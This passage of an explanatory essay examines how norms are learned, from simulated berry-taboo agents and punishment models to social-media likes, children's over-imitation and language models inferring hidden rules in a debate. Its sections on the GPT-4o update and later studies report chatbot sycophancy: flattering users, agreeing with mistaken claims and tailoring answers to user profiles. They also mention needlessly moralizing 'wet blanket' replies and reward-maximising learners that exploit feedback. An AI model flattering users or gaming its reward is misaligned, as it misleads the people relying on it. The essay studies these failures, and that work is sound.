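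This works only if silly rules use up few points, because punishers lose points in every interaction to signal that they will punish. In a group with 60 percent punishers, a member gains on average 0.2 points as the victim under an important rule. Each member is the victim half the time, so the average gain is 0.1 points per important interaction. If 95 percent of interactions involve silly rules, a punisher signals 20 times for each important interaction. At 0.02 points per signal, the punisher loses 0.4 points, four times the gain. In simulations with signals at 0.02 points, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly, while groups with few kept their members.

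This explanation is compatible with the one based on practice, but its agents must know all the rules from the start and keep track of how likely others are to enforce them, much like people with Bicchieri's empirical expectations. The berry agents start with neither kind of knowledge. Researchers have also suggested that silly rules may serve as signals of group membership that take little effort, or may survive because people cannot tell which of their traditions matter. For example, many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution, which prevents long-term harm to health, but they often don't know why it helps. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses made-up rules to test whether language models can learn norms that their training data did not contain.

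### Enforcing a rule without the concept of one

Köster and colleagues emphasize that their agents start with no representation of a norm, a violation or a punishment. They only have to learn how pixels, actions and rewards are related. The networks may have developed some internal equivalent of a rule, but the agents' behavior can be explained without one.

An agent can enforce the taboo perfectly without knowing which berries are taboo, because it only has to pursue agents of a certain color. An agent that complies never sees its own mark and only has to avoid berries of a color that has tended to precede a loss. Unless agents have learned about the poison itself, they cannot tell the important rule from the silly one. By Hart's test they have not adopted a norm, because they use the mark only to predict what will happen, as his observer uses the red light. Köster and colleagues write that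 agents learn to punish any behavior that they are rewarded for punishing.

The agents' behavior can still look principled. In the empty room, trained agents tended to leave taboo berries alone even though no one was there to punish them. But their learning was switched off, so, like the scolded driver, they could not discover that the penalty had gone. A better test would let them keep learning in a world where nobody punishes. The payoffs alone suggest that they would go back to eating the harmless taboo berry, and the poisonous one too if they had never connected it with its delayed effects. Announcing a new taboo would have no effect until punishments followed, because the agents cannot recognize a rule as a rule.

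### What the environment supplies

The agents learned to enforce and obey a taboo that they did not create. The program specifies which berries are taboo, marks every offender without error and gives 15 points for each correct punishment. Köster and colleagues built in this reward for punishing instead of the drive to follow norms that Andrighetto and colleagues gave their simulated agents.

They defend the mark with the example of medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly declare acts unlawful but nobody had the job of enforcing the law. Citizens had to shun outlaws and could take their property. A central authority can classify conduct while ordinary people carry out the punishment. Unlike a color on a screen, though, a human classification can be disputed, and people who disagree about whether someone has broken a rule may punish the wrong person or nobody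 at all.

The reward for punishing is a more serious limitation. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the agents a "hefty reward" for it and have not shown that punishment would evolve without one. They suggest that people might get a similar reward from a slight tendency to punish what others punish, combined with penalties for those who don't, but the simulation includes neither. It also has only 12 agents per population, and none of them can leave.

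### Punishment can stabilize almost anything

Evolutionary theorists have tried to explain where the willingness to punish comes from. According to a result that Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarize, if punishing benefits the punisher on balance, as in the berry world, it may spread at first but cannot become more than moderately common. If punishing makes the punisher worse off on balance, people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish.

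Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed a way around this in their 1992 paper "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups". They considered "moralists", who comply with a rule and punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. Once moralists are common, anyone who stops complying or stops punishing is punished. This works whatever the rule requires, which is why the title says "anything else". Boyd and Richerson's examples include wearing a tie and eating the brains of dead relatives.

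A later model by Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, makes it easy to see why the content drops out. Each person who complies pays a cost c, and the group shares a benefit, which comes to b per person if everyone complies. Suppose that nearly everyone is a moralist and a small fraction e of the population breaks the rule. The cost of punishing is k, and the penalty for the offender is p, each multiplied by the share of people on the other side. The payoffs are:

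- Moralist: b(1 − e) − c − ke
- Rule-breaker: b(1 − e) − p(1 − e)

Both receive the same shared benefit, so it cancels out of the comparison. Moralists do better as long as

e < (p − c) / (p + k)

With a penalty of 2 and costs of 1 for complying and for punishing, the rule can withstand rule-breakers until they make up a third of the group. This condition does not include the benefit b, so the threshold would be the same if b were zero or negative. Similarly, the 11 percent threshold in the berry world depends on the value of a berry and the size of the penalty, but not on whether the berry is poisonous.

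Targeted penalties are important to this result. In *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems* (2005), Sripada considers ten people who try to sustain cooperation by agreeing to stop cooperating if anyone defects. When one does, the other nine must stop cooperating, which harms them as well as the offender. Punishment can target the offender alone. Sripada argues that punishment, rather than this kind of reciprocity, sustains moral norms, and that this could help explain why moral norms differ so much between societies.

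Fowler objects that people can often choose not to take part, for instance by hunting alone, and get a fixed payoff s. Moralists can then establish themselves and persist only if b − c is greater than s, so punishment cannot sustain a practice that leaves people worse off than they would be on their own. The objection holds where people are free to leave and can give up one practice without losing the others, but they usually have to accept or reject a group's practices together. A group whose other rules are valuable can therefore keep a pointless taboo as long as belonging is still better than leaving. For the same reason, the silly rules in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model could lower members' payoffs only slightly.

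*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants punished others to make them contribute, even though the contributions left the group worse off. The paper suggests that they may have been applying a norm of fairness, under which those who contribute expect the same of others, or a norm of generosity, under which people with resources should share them. Either norm makes sense in most situations where people pool resources, but participants seem to have carried it over to a game in which contributing wasted money. The berry agents could not make this mistake because they had no existing norm to apply.

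## Learning from approval: social media users and a chatbot tuned on thumbs-up

The berry agents learned to obey a rule by losing points. People also learn from approval, and social media platforms record it unusually well because they log the time of every post and the likes it receives. Chatbot companies collect similar data when users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Users who press these buttons may be applying a norm, or they may simply like what they see.

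### Likes and the timing of posts

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people post on social media much as laboratory animals press a lever for food. They analyzed more than a million posts by 4,168 people, of whom 2,039 used Instagram and the rest belonged to forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They measured the time between one post and the next.

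Their model balances two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means going without likes, which matters more to someone who has been getting a lot of them. In a simple version, let τ be the gap, C the person's sensitivity to effort and R the average reward per unit of time. If the effort cost is C/τ and the cost of waiting is R × τ, their sum is smallest when

τ = √(C / R)

A person whose average reward quadruples should therefore halve the gap. The person estimates R from experience, using the same kind of error correction that the scolded driver uses.

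Lindström and colleagues compared this model with one in which each person posts at a steady pace regardless of likes. The learning model fit about 70 percent of the Instagram users better. Their gaps between posts were about 18 percent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when the estimated average reward was high than when it was low. On the three forums, the differences were 8, 16 and 18 percent.

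This pattern could have other explanations. For example, someone on vacation may take better pictures and also post more often. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. Each post received likes that supposedly came from other participants, 0 to 9 in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. Participants waited 10.9 percent longer between posts when likes were scarce (p = 0.013), so likes affect how often people post, though not by much.

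In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users timed their posts. The best models combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes. Frequent posters were more habitual. Someone who keeps posting after the likes stop may therefore be doing so out of habit, rather than because they have come to value posting for its own sake.

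### Likes for moral outrage

No norm requires gardeners to post more often, so we learn little about norms from when they post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied the content of posts. They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. An outraged tweet is often itself a sanction, so likes for outrage resemble the 15 points the berry agents received for punishing an offender.

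The researchers trained a program to recognize outrage using 26,000 labeled tweets, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The others, who were generally less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

If the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled on one day, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage on the next. This estimate controls for how much the user tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect is small, although Brady and colleagues note that it could add up over time. It was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, as one would expect if they had already done most of their learning.

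Users also see what other people post, and might express outrage because it is common in their network. The researchers could not measure outrage among the users' more than 27 million friends and followers, so they estimated how politically extreme each network was, assuming that people in extreme networks express more outrage. Users in more extreme networks did express more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own politics. These users also responded less to likes and shares. But people choose whom to follow, and those who enjoy outrage may seek out extreme networks.

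Two experiments with 120 participants each removed this element of choice. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a new "network". For half of them, nine of the tweets expressed outrage, while the other half saw only neutral tweets. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes they got. Brady and colleagues took the first choice as a measure of norm learning, because no feedback had yet arrived, and the change over later choices as a measure of learning from feedback. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes whichever tweets people had seen:

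| | Feed mostly outraged | Feed neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of choosing outrage at the start | About 4.9 to 1 | About 1 to 1.7 |
| Increase in those odds per trial | 4 percent | 10 percent |

The second experiment gave more likes to whichever kind of tweet matched the feed. Feedback again had a smaller effect on people who had seen an outraged feed. Brady and colleagues suggest that these people needed feedback less because they already knew what the network favored, or that they had internalized the norm. The effect may also have been smaller because about five in six of them (odds of 4.9 to 1) chose outrage at the start, which left less room for an increase.

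The first choice probably does not measure norm learning, if that means acquiring a normative belief. Participants were told to learn what their network preferred and had an incentive to collect likes, and the outraged tweets in the feed displayed more likes than the neutral ones. They could have chosen outrage because they predicted that it would be popular. In Bicchieri's terms, that prediction is an empirical expectation, and the task did not require them to think that anyone ought to be outraged.

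Such expectations can also be wrong. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were about something they had just posted, and compared the answers with how outraged observers thought they were. The observers consistently overestimated the outrage. People who take their cue from a feed may therefore be trying to match a level of outrage that others do not feel.

### Praise as a message

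Lindström and Brady treat likes as something people try to get more of. But people often praise someone to tell them they did the right thing. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied whether people who teach with rewards and punishments intend them as reinforcement or as communication. In their example, an owner wants a dog called Fido to walk along a garden path into the house.

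Suppose that the path is four steps long and the owner gives Fido a biscuit, worth 1 point, for every step toward the house. Fido has time for 20 steps. He can walk straight in, or he can go one step forward and one step back eight times before walking in. The totals depend on what the owner does when he steps back:

| Feedback for each step back | Walks straight in | Loops eight times first |
|---|---|---|
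| None (0) | 4 points | 12 points |
| Mild scolding (−0.5) | 4 points | 8 points |
| Firm scolding (−1) | 4 points | 4 points |

A dog that only wants to maximize points will keep stepping forward and back unless a step back loses at least as much as a step forward gains. With no time limit, it would never go in. The owner could also prevent this by giving biscuits only at the door.

A learner that treats feedback as a message instead tries to work out what the owner wants. It starts with some idea of how likely each possible target is, and updates it according to

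P(target given feedback) ∝ P(feedback given target) × P(target)

Suppose Fido thinks his owner is equally likely to want him in the house or pacing up and down. He thinks the chance of a scolding for stepping back is 90 percent if she wants him in the house and 10 percent if she wants him to pace. After one scolding, he is 90 percent confident that he should go into the house, and he does so even though pacing would earn more biscuits.

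In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 39 people trained 24 imaginary dogs, each of which took one step on a grid of nine tiles. The feedback ranged from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Thirty-six participants gave feedback that a points-maximizing dog could exploit by going in circles. One loop, up the path and back through the flower beds, earned an average of 1.20 points. Participants had no chance to notice the problem because each dog took only one step. But the researchers found the same tendency in later experiments, where people taught a dog that improved over time or programs that learned from their feedback.

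Fifteen participants mostly rewarded steps in the right direction and punished the rest. Another 16 rewarded any step along the path, even away from the house, and punished any step into the garden. This second group seems to have been communicating which places were permitted and which were forbidden. That is close to stating a norm, but a learner that only adds up its rewards does not pick it up.

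### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fine-tunes its models with several reward signals, which reflect, for instance, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In April 2025 the company released an update to its GPT-4o model that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the following timeline:

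- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began to release the update and finished the next day.
- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring, the company decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation.
- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

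ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favor agreeable answers.

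A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, with the same ratings, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins whenever user ratings make up more than a third of the total.

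OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including one to how the model used memories of past conversations, and the company did not report the effect of removing the thumbs signal alone. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

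User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the update. The company had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. Its release checks did not test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on ratings from people who were not applying that norm.

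### Flattery in newer models

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the matter is open to doubt. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as inappropriate only when the model should have corrected or questioned the user. They gave 3,298 test messages to 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent, so a model trained with current methods need not be very sycophantic.

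All 14 models agreed more when a one-paragraph profile of the user came before the message. The increase averaged about 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This suggests that many models adjust their answers to the person they are talking to, whereas a norm of honesty applies no matter who that person is.

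Flattery also occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined 37,657 conversations in which people asked its model Claude for advice. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic then focused on relationship advice in training. Its later models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were significantly less sycophantic when continuing conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. These percentages are not comparable with the results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, because the rate of sycophancy depends heavily on the test. For example, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when users phrase their view as a question instead of an assertion.

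Researchers disagree about how much of this flattery comes from training on approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between answers. For each one they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one:

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
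| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak and partly justified, because many users' claims were correct. But users of Chatbot Arena clearly favored agreement with mistaken claims about morals and relationships, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favored disagreement. This contrast does not come only from who was judging, because the datasets also differ in the questions people asked and the answers they could choose from.

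Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most of models' sycophancy arises before they learn from preferences. They tested three openly documented models at each stage of training. After fine-tuning on sample answers, the models were already at least 92 percent as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One model, SmolLM3, sided with users' stated opinions 71 percent of the time after pre-training, 92 percent after fine-tuning on sample answers, and still 92 percent after preference training.

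On this evidence, these models acquired most of their flattery through something closer to imitation. That does not contradict OpenAI's account, because Yang and colleagues did not study an update that used ratings from live users. Approval may also influence models indirectly. OpenAI says existing models write some of the sample answers it trains on, so if those models have learned to please, their successors could copy the habit.

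Another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that a reward can produce flattery even when nobody asks for flattery. They trained a small model on scores from an AI judge, using rubrics that promoted or discouraged 20 values such as empathy and social harmony. The instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness penalized answers that challenged the user's position. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained to discourage them. The researchers had picked values they expected to have this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results.

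### When approval teaches the norm

Approval is a good guide to a norm if the people who give it know the norm, can see whether the learner followed it, and have no other reason to approve. A driving instructor can see whether a pupil stopped at a red light, and gains nothing if the pupil runs it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right in a quarrel may find it hard to judge the answer, and would probably like to be told they were right.

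Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study in *Science* in which Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues gave AI models about 2,000 stories from an online forum. The forum's readers had mostly judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize, yet they trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. A chatbot trained on these people's ratings would have been rewarded for answers that made them less likely to repair a relationship.

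Better judges would help, but a learner that simply maximizes approval would still exploit any gap between what the judges reward and what the norm requires, as Fido does on the path. A learner that treats approval as evidence of what the norm requires can cope with such gaps and discount approval it has reason to distrust. Similarly, a manager who wants to be funny, and not just to get laughs, stops taking the staff's laughter as a sign of being funny after realizing that they laugh at every joke.

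One way to distinguish the two kinds of learner is to praise them for a clear mistake. If a user praises a chatbot for confirming a false date, a model that has adopted a norm of accuracy should correct the date even if it loses the praise. But a model may also correct people because its trainers rewarded disagreement. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" answers, which are needlessly discouraging or moralizing. A convincing test would therefore include both users who are right and users who are wrong, and check whether the model agrees only with those who are right.

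## Newcomers who copy too much: children and language models

Some of what a group's members do is required, some is useful and some is mere habit. A newcomer can conform by copying all of it without working out which is which. Over-imitation means copying actions that serve no purpose and that no norm requires. Children do it readily, and recent experiments suggest that language models do too. Many children seem to treat the useless actions as rules, at least to the extent of scolding others who leave them out. It is less clear whether language models treat them as rules.

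### Why children copy useless actions

Suppose an adult taps the top of a box, opens its door and takes out a toy. Many children who watch this will tap the box as well, even though the tapping visibly has nothing to do with the door. Psychologists have offered three explanations. The children may be confused about cause and effect, and think the tapping helps. They may copy the adult to please her or be like her. Or they may think the tapping is part of doing the task properly, just as soccer players have to move the ball without their hands although hands would work better.

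In *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning*, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2010) tested whether causal confusion or norm learning better explains why children copy unnecessary actions. Four-year-olds usually left out the unnecessary action if an adult had already performed it, so they were not repeating it blindly. The researchers also asked five-year-olds what they needed to do to reach the goal. Most named a comparable action that was necessary, but most did not name the unnecessary one. They could explain what the necessary action was for, but were unsure about the purpose of the unnecessary one. These answers are evidence against causal confusion, but weaker evidence for a norm, because a child who thought that everyone ought to perform the unnecessary action might also have named it.

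A child who believes in a norm should object when someone else breaks it. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, looked for such objections among 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds. Each child played three games. In one, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. The clock hand was not connected to the bell. For about half the children, the adult first showed how to ring the bell, then demonstrated the whole sequence and called it "daxing", a made-up word. For the rest, she said only that she was going to ring the bell. After the child's first turn, a puppet played twice, once with the useless action and once without it, and succeeded both times. Then the child played again.

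Every child copied a useless action at least once on their first turns, and all but one did so on their second turns, after seeing the puppet succeed without it. The children protested in 29 percent of the trials in which the puppet omitted the action, and hardly ever when the puppet performed it. About half the children protested at least once. In 84 percent of the clear protests, they used explicitly normative language, such as saying the puppet "must" do it like this.

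Confusion about causes does not easily explain why a child would complain about a missing step after the bell has rung, and a wish to be like the adult does not explain why the child expects the puppet to copy the adult too. A puppet that promises to "dax" and skips a step has arguably not daxed, so the child may only be correcting its use of the made-up word. But the five-year-olds also called the omission wrong, and the full sequence right, more often than chance when the puppet had promised only to ring the bells. The three-year-olds' answers were no better than chance in either condition, perhaps because the question was too hard for them.

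Children protested more often about daxing than about ringing the bells, but they copied at similar rates in both conditions. About half never protested. Some of these children may have been shy, and others may have copied the action without believing that anyone had to perform it, so a child's copying alone is poor evidence of a normative belief.

When children did infer a norm, they did so too quickly. Nobody had told them that the clock hand mattered or punished them for leaving it alone. Keupp and colleagues call this readiness to see norms where there are none "promiscuous normativity". Children can therefore mistake one person's conduct for a rule, and they differ from an indiscriminate copier mainly in how they act on that mistake, for example by correcting a puppet.

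### When copying has a price

Over-imitation need not be foolish. Let p be the probability that an action is required, L the loss from omitting an action that is required, and c the cost of performing it. Copying the action is worthwhile if

pL > c

When copying has no drawback, it makes sense to copy any action that has even a small chance of being required. If skipping a required action loses 10 points, and an action has a 10 percent chance of being required, copying it makes sense as long as doing so loses less than 1 point. A sensible copier should therefore become more selective as the drawbacks of copying grow, and should first drop the actions that look least like rules.

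In *Rational over-imitation*, Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016) found that preschoolers copied useless actions more selectively when those actions had material costs. In another experiment, 93 children aged four to six learned to earn stickers by placing tokens in a tube. Some children then saw the adult add costly actions that resembled a ritual, and they copied these faithfully even though they earned fewer stickers. Others saw costly actions that did not resemble a ritual, ignored them, and earned as many stickers as they could. If children take a ritual as a sign that the action matters to the group, p is higher for them and copying is worth a greater cost.

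Children can also use the number of people who perform an action to decide whether to copy it. In most experiments, everyone the child watches does the same thing. *Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly "optimal-" rather than "over-" imitators* (2018) varied whether they did, and found that children selectively copied the majority. Pauen (2026), in *Watch me*, reports that normative language affected preschoolers' over-imitation in the laboratory but not outside it. In *‘Over-imitation’*, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed a decade of research on the behavior and concluded that it is flexible and normally serves children well.

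### A debate with a hidden rule

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield uses the term normative competence for the ability to work out, from interaction alone, which norms a community enforces, and to follow them. In *Reading the Room*, Andrea Wynn, Hadfield and colleagues argue that AI systems need this ability because norms are too numerous, too changeable and often too arbitrary for developers to teach in advance. In their view, a model that has learned people's general preferences may still not know how to behave in a workplace or an online forum with its own customs.

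Language models can already recognize familiar norms, which is a different skill. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about norms such as knocking before entering a room, not littering and keeping one's place in a line. The models had to say what the norm was, whom it applied to, and whether anyone had broken it or scolded an offender. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL answered correctly more than 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o had also written the stories, which may have helped it, but any model could have learned these norms from its training data.

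Wynn and colleagues therefore invented a community whose rules a model could not already know. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano know the rule and follow it. The newcomer runs on Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model. All three work on the same 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and discuss each one over several rounds.

Suppose that every message must contain a lightning-bolt emoji. If the newcomer's message has one, the other agents share their answers and reasoning, which the newcomer can use to improve its own answer. If the emoji is missing, they reply "No response." This sanction is deliberately uninformative, as silence and exclusion often are among people. Nobody tells the newcomer about the rule. Its instructions only encourage it to debate and to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others are unwilling to engage. In some rounds it watches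 the others without taking part. On the first question it watches in every round except the last, and the probability of watching falls to zero by the end.

There are 48 possible rules. Ten involve made-up words, such as starting each message with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". The other 38 concern things such as symbols, set phrases and word counts. Pointless rules can be useful to a group, as the model of silly rules suggested, but their purpose here is to ensure that a newcomer who follows one learned it from the community.

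### Memory alone, and four modules

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates, including what it sent and received. Its accuracy stayed below 30 percent, far below what it achieved when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model, also mostly failed to follow the rules when it replaced the small model.

The models may have failed because they couldn't find the rule or because they never looked for one. The record appeared under the heading "Memory of past discussions", with no suggestion that it might explain the silence. A person who got no answer from two colleagues round after round would probably wonder why, so failing to look is still a lack of normative competence. But developers could fix a failure to look much more easily than an inability to tell which behavior a group enforces.

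Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module. The newcomer drafts a message, and a second model edits the draft before it goes out. They tried four designs, which differ in the evidence that the second model receives and what it does with it:

| Module | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Transcripts of earlier conversations | Edit the draft to match the patterns in them |
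| Infer + Edit | Transcripts in which the others follow the rule | State the rule in a sentence or two, then apply it |
| Contrastive | The same, plus messages from the newcomer that met with silence | Find the simplest rule that separates the two sets, then apply it |
| Theory of Mind | The other agents' messages and the newcomer's own | Estimate what each agent believes the rule is, revise the newcomer's own guess, then apply it |

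Direct Edit, the only module that never states a rule, performed best, with messages following the rule 61 percent of the time on average. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the underlying model, reaching 63 percent with Gemma 4 31B but only 12 percent with GPT-5 nano and 6 percent with Qwen3 8B. If it guesses the wrong rule at the first step, every later edit follows that wrong rule. The Contrastive module learned some rules well and others not at all. With Qwen3 8B, for example, it followed a rule to include a star symbol 79 percent of the time but never followed a rule to include a star emoji.

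The Theory of Mind module did well on symbols. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B on six rules of different kinds, it followed the rule 20 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Infer + Edit. Adding estimates of what the other agents thought about the newcomer gave 21 percent, as did adding confidence scores. Neither change made a detectable difference, given only six rules and a standard error of about 15 points.

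The type of rule mattered as well. These are averages across modules and models:

| Type of rule | Example | Rate of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Insert a made-up word, or begin or end in a set way | Begin with "gramblix" | About 45% |
| Use a word at least so many times | "Correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Replace a word with a made-up one | "Drendal" for "and" | 30% |
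| Use a word an exact number of times | "True" exactly twice | 17% |

Low rates at the bottom of the table do not show that the models failed to find the rule. Someone may know that "true" must appear exactly twice and still lose count, and even Gemma 4 31B managed exact counts only 28 percent of the time. Another comparison is harder to explain this way, because its two rules are equally easy to follow. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time when that was the rule, but with "zorbax" only 2 percent of the time when that was the rule. An agent that had understood that each message must begin with a certain made-up word should have done about as well on both, unless it saw much better examples of one.

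### Quirks that nobody enforces

In these tests, almost any consistent pattern in the other agents' messages was likely to be the rule, so a pure imitator could do well. Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents their own quirks. The rule might be to include a lightning bolt, while one agent also adds stars and another uses the word "velmish". The other agents don't give anyone the silent treatment for leaving out a star. Wynn and colleagues measured over-imitation as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied any of the quirks.

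The better a combination of module and model followed the rule, the more it copied the quirks, and many combinations copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which are supposed to use the sanctions, still over-imitated, though somewhat less. More accurate descriptions of the rule did not solve the problem either. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt but also required stars, "side" and "velmish". It also invented uses for the symbols, with bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points in lists. In another case, where the rule was to include a star, the Contrastive module required only "velmish".

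The comparison between quirks and rule is less damning than it sounds. Suppose that an agent copies each feature it sees half the time, with no preference for quirks. If there is one rule and three quirks, it follows the rule in 50 percent of messages but copies at least one quirk in

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent

of them, assuming that it copies each feature independently. "Side" is also an ordinary word that a newcomer may use without copying anyone. The figures therefore fit an agent that copies indiscriminately, and do not show that quirks attract models more than rules do.

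It is also fair to ask whether the newcomer could have told the rule from the quirks. If it suspects both the bolt and the star, only some messages help:

| Message contains | Reply | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | "No response." | Either could be required |
| Both | Answers and reasoning | Either could be required |
| Star only | "No response." | The star is not enough |
| Bolt only | Answers and reasoning | The star is not required |

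The Contrastive module mostly had to compare the first two kinds of message, the newcomer's failures and the other agents' successes. In that comparison, everything the others do and the newcomer doesn't looks equally important. But watching the other agents also provided the information in the last row, because one of them never used stars and its partner still answered. A learner that copied only what both agents did would have found the rule.

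The Theory of Mind module's results are the most telling because it was instructed to look for what was present in every message from the other agents and absent from the newcomer's. A star that only one agent used fails this test, yet the module included it in its description of the rule. The two agents read each other's messages, however, and may have picked up each other's quirks, which would have made the star look like a shared practice. Counting how often each agent displayed each quirk would show whether this happened.

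Direct Edit, by contrast, had instructions to make the draft consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts. The quirks were among those patterns, so the module was following its instructions when it copied them. Its over-imitation is therefore weak evidence about whether the underlying model could have identified the rule.

### A limit of 200 words

Even an agent that could tell the difference might have copied the quirks to be safe. Adding a star takes almost no effort, while silence deprives the newcomer of two useful answers, so by the inequality above it makes sense to copy anything that might be required. To give copying a drawback, Wynn and colleagues capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the other agents quirks that take up a lot of space. These included opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, beginning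 with a run of alliterative sentences from A to Z, setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps, and presenting it as a timeline with six dated entries.

A sonnet with about eight words a line uses about 112 of the 200 words, and 26 alliterative sentences of five words each use 130. A newcomer that copies either has little room left to reason about the question, and one that copies both has no room because together they exceed 200 words.

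If the models had weighed the burden of copying as the preschoolers did, they would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Instead, accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly all modules and models. Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, lost more than half its performance on both measures with every module. The falls were greatest where over-imitation had been most common, so Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying. They conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

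The most natural reading of this pattern is that the newcomer kept copying, but the test changed the quirks and the limit together. A single emoji may be much harder to notice among sonnets and timelines than among a few stars, with or without a limit. Testing the same long quirks without the limit would show how much of the loss the limit caused. The limit was also not entirely new, because the newcomer's standard instructions already asked for fewer than 200 words.

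Breaking the rule under the limit also doesn't always mean that the model failed to identify it. Several rules concern the end of the message, such as closing with "klomble" or a farewell. A message that runs over the limit and loses its ending breaks such a rule even if the model had identified it. The answer to the question may be cut off too, which would lower accuracy. The model has still made a poor decision about the sonnet, but the mistake may be in planning the message rather than in identifying what the group requires.

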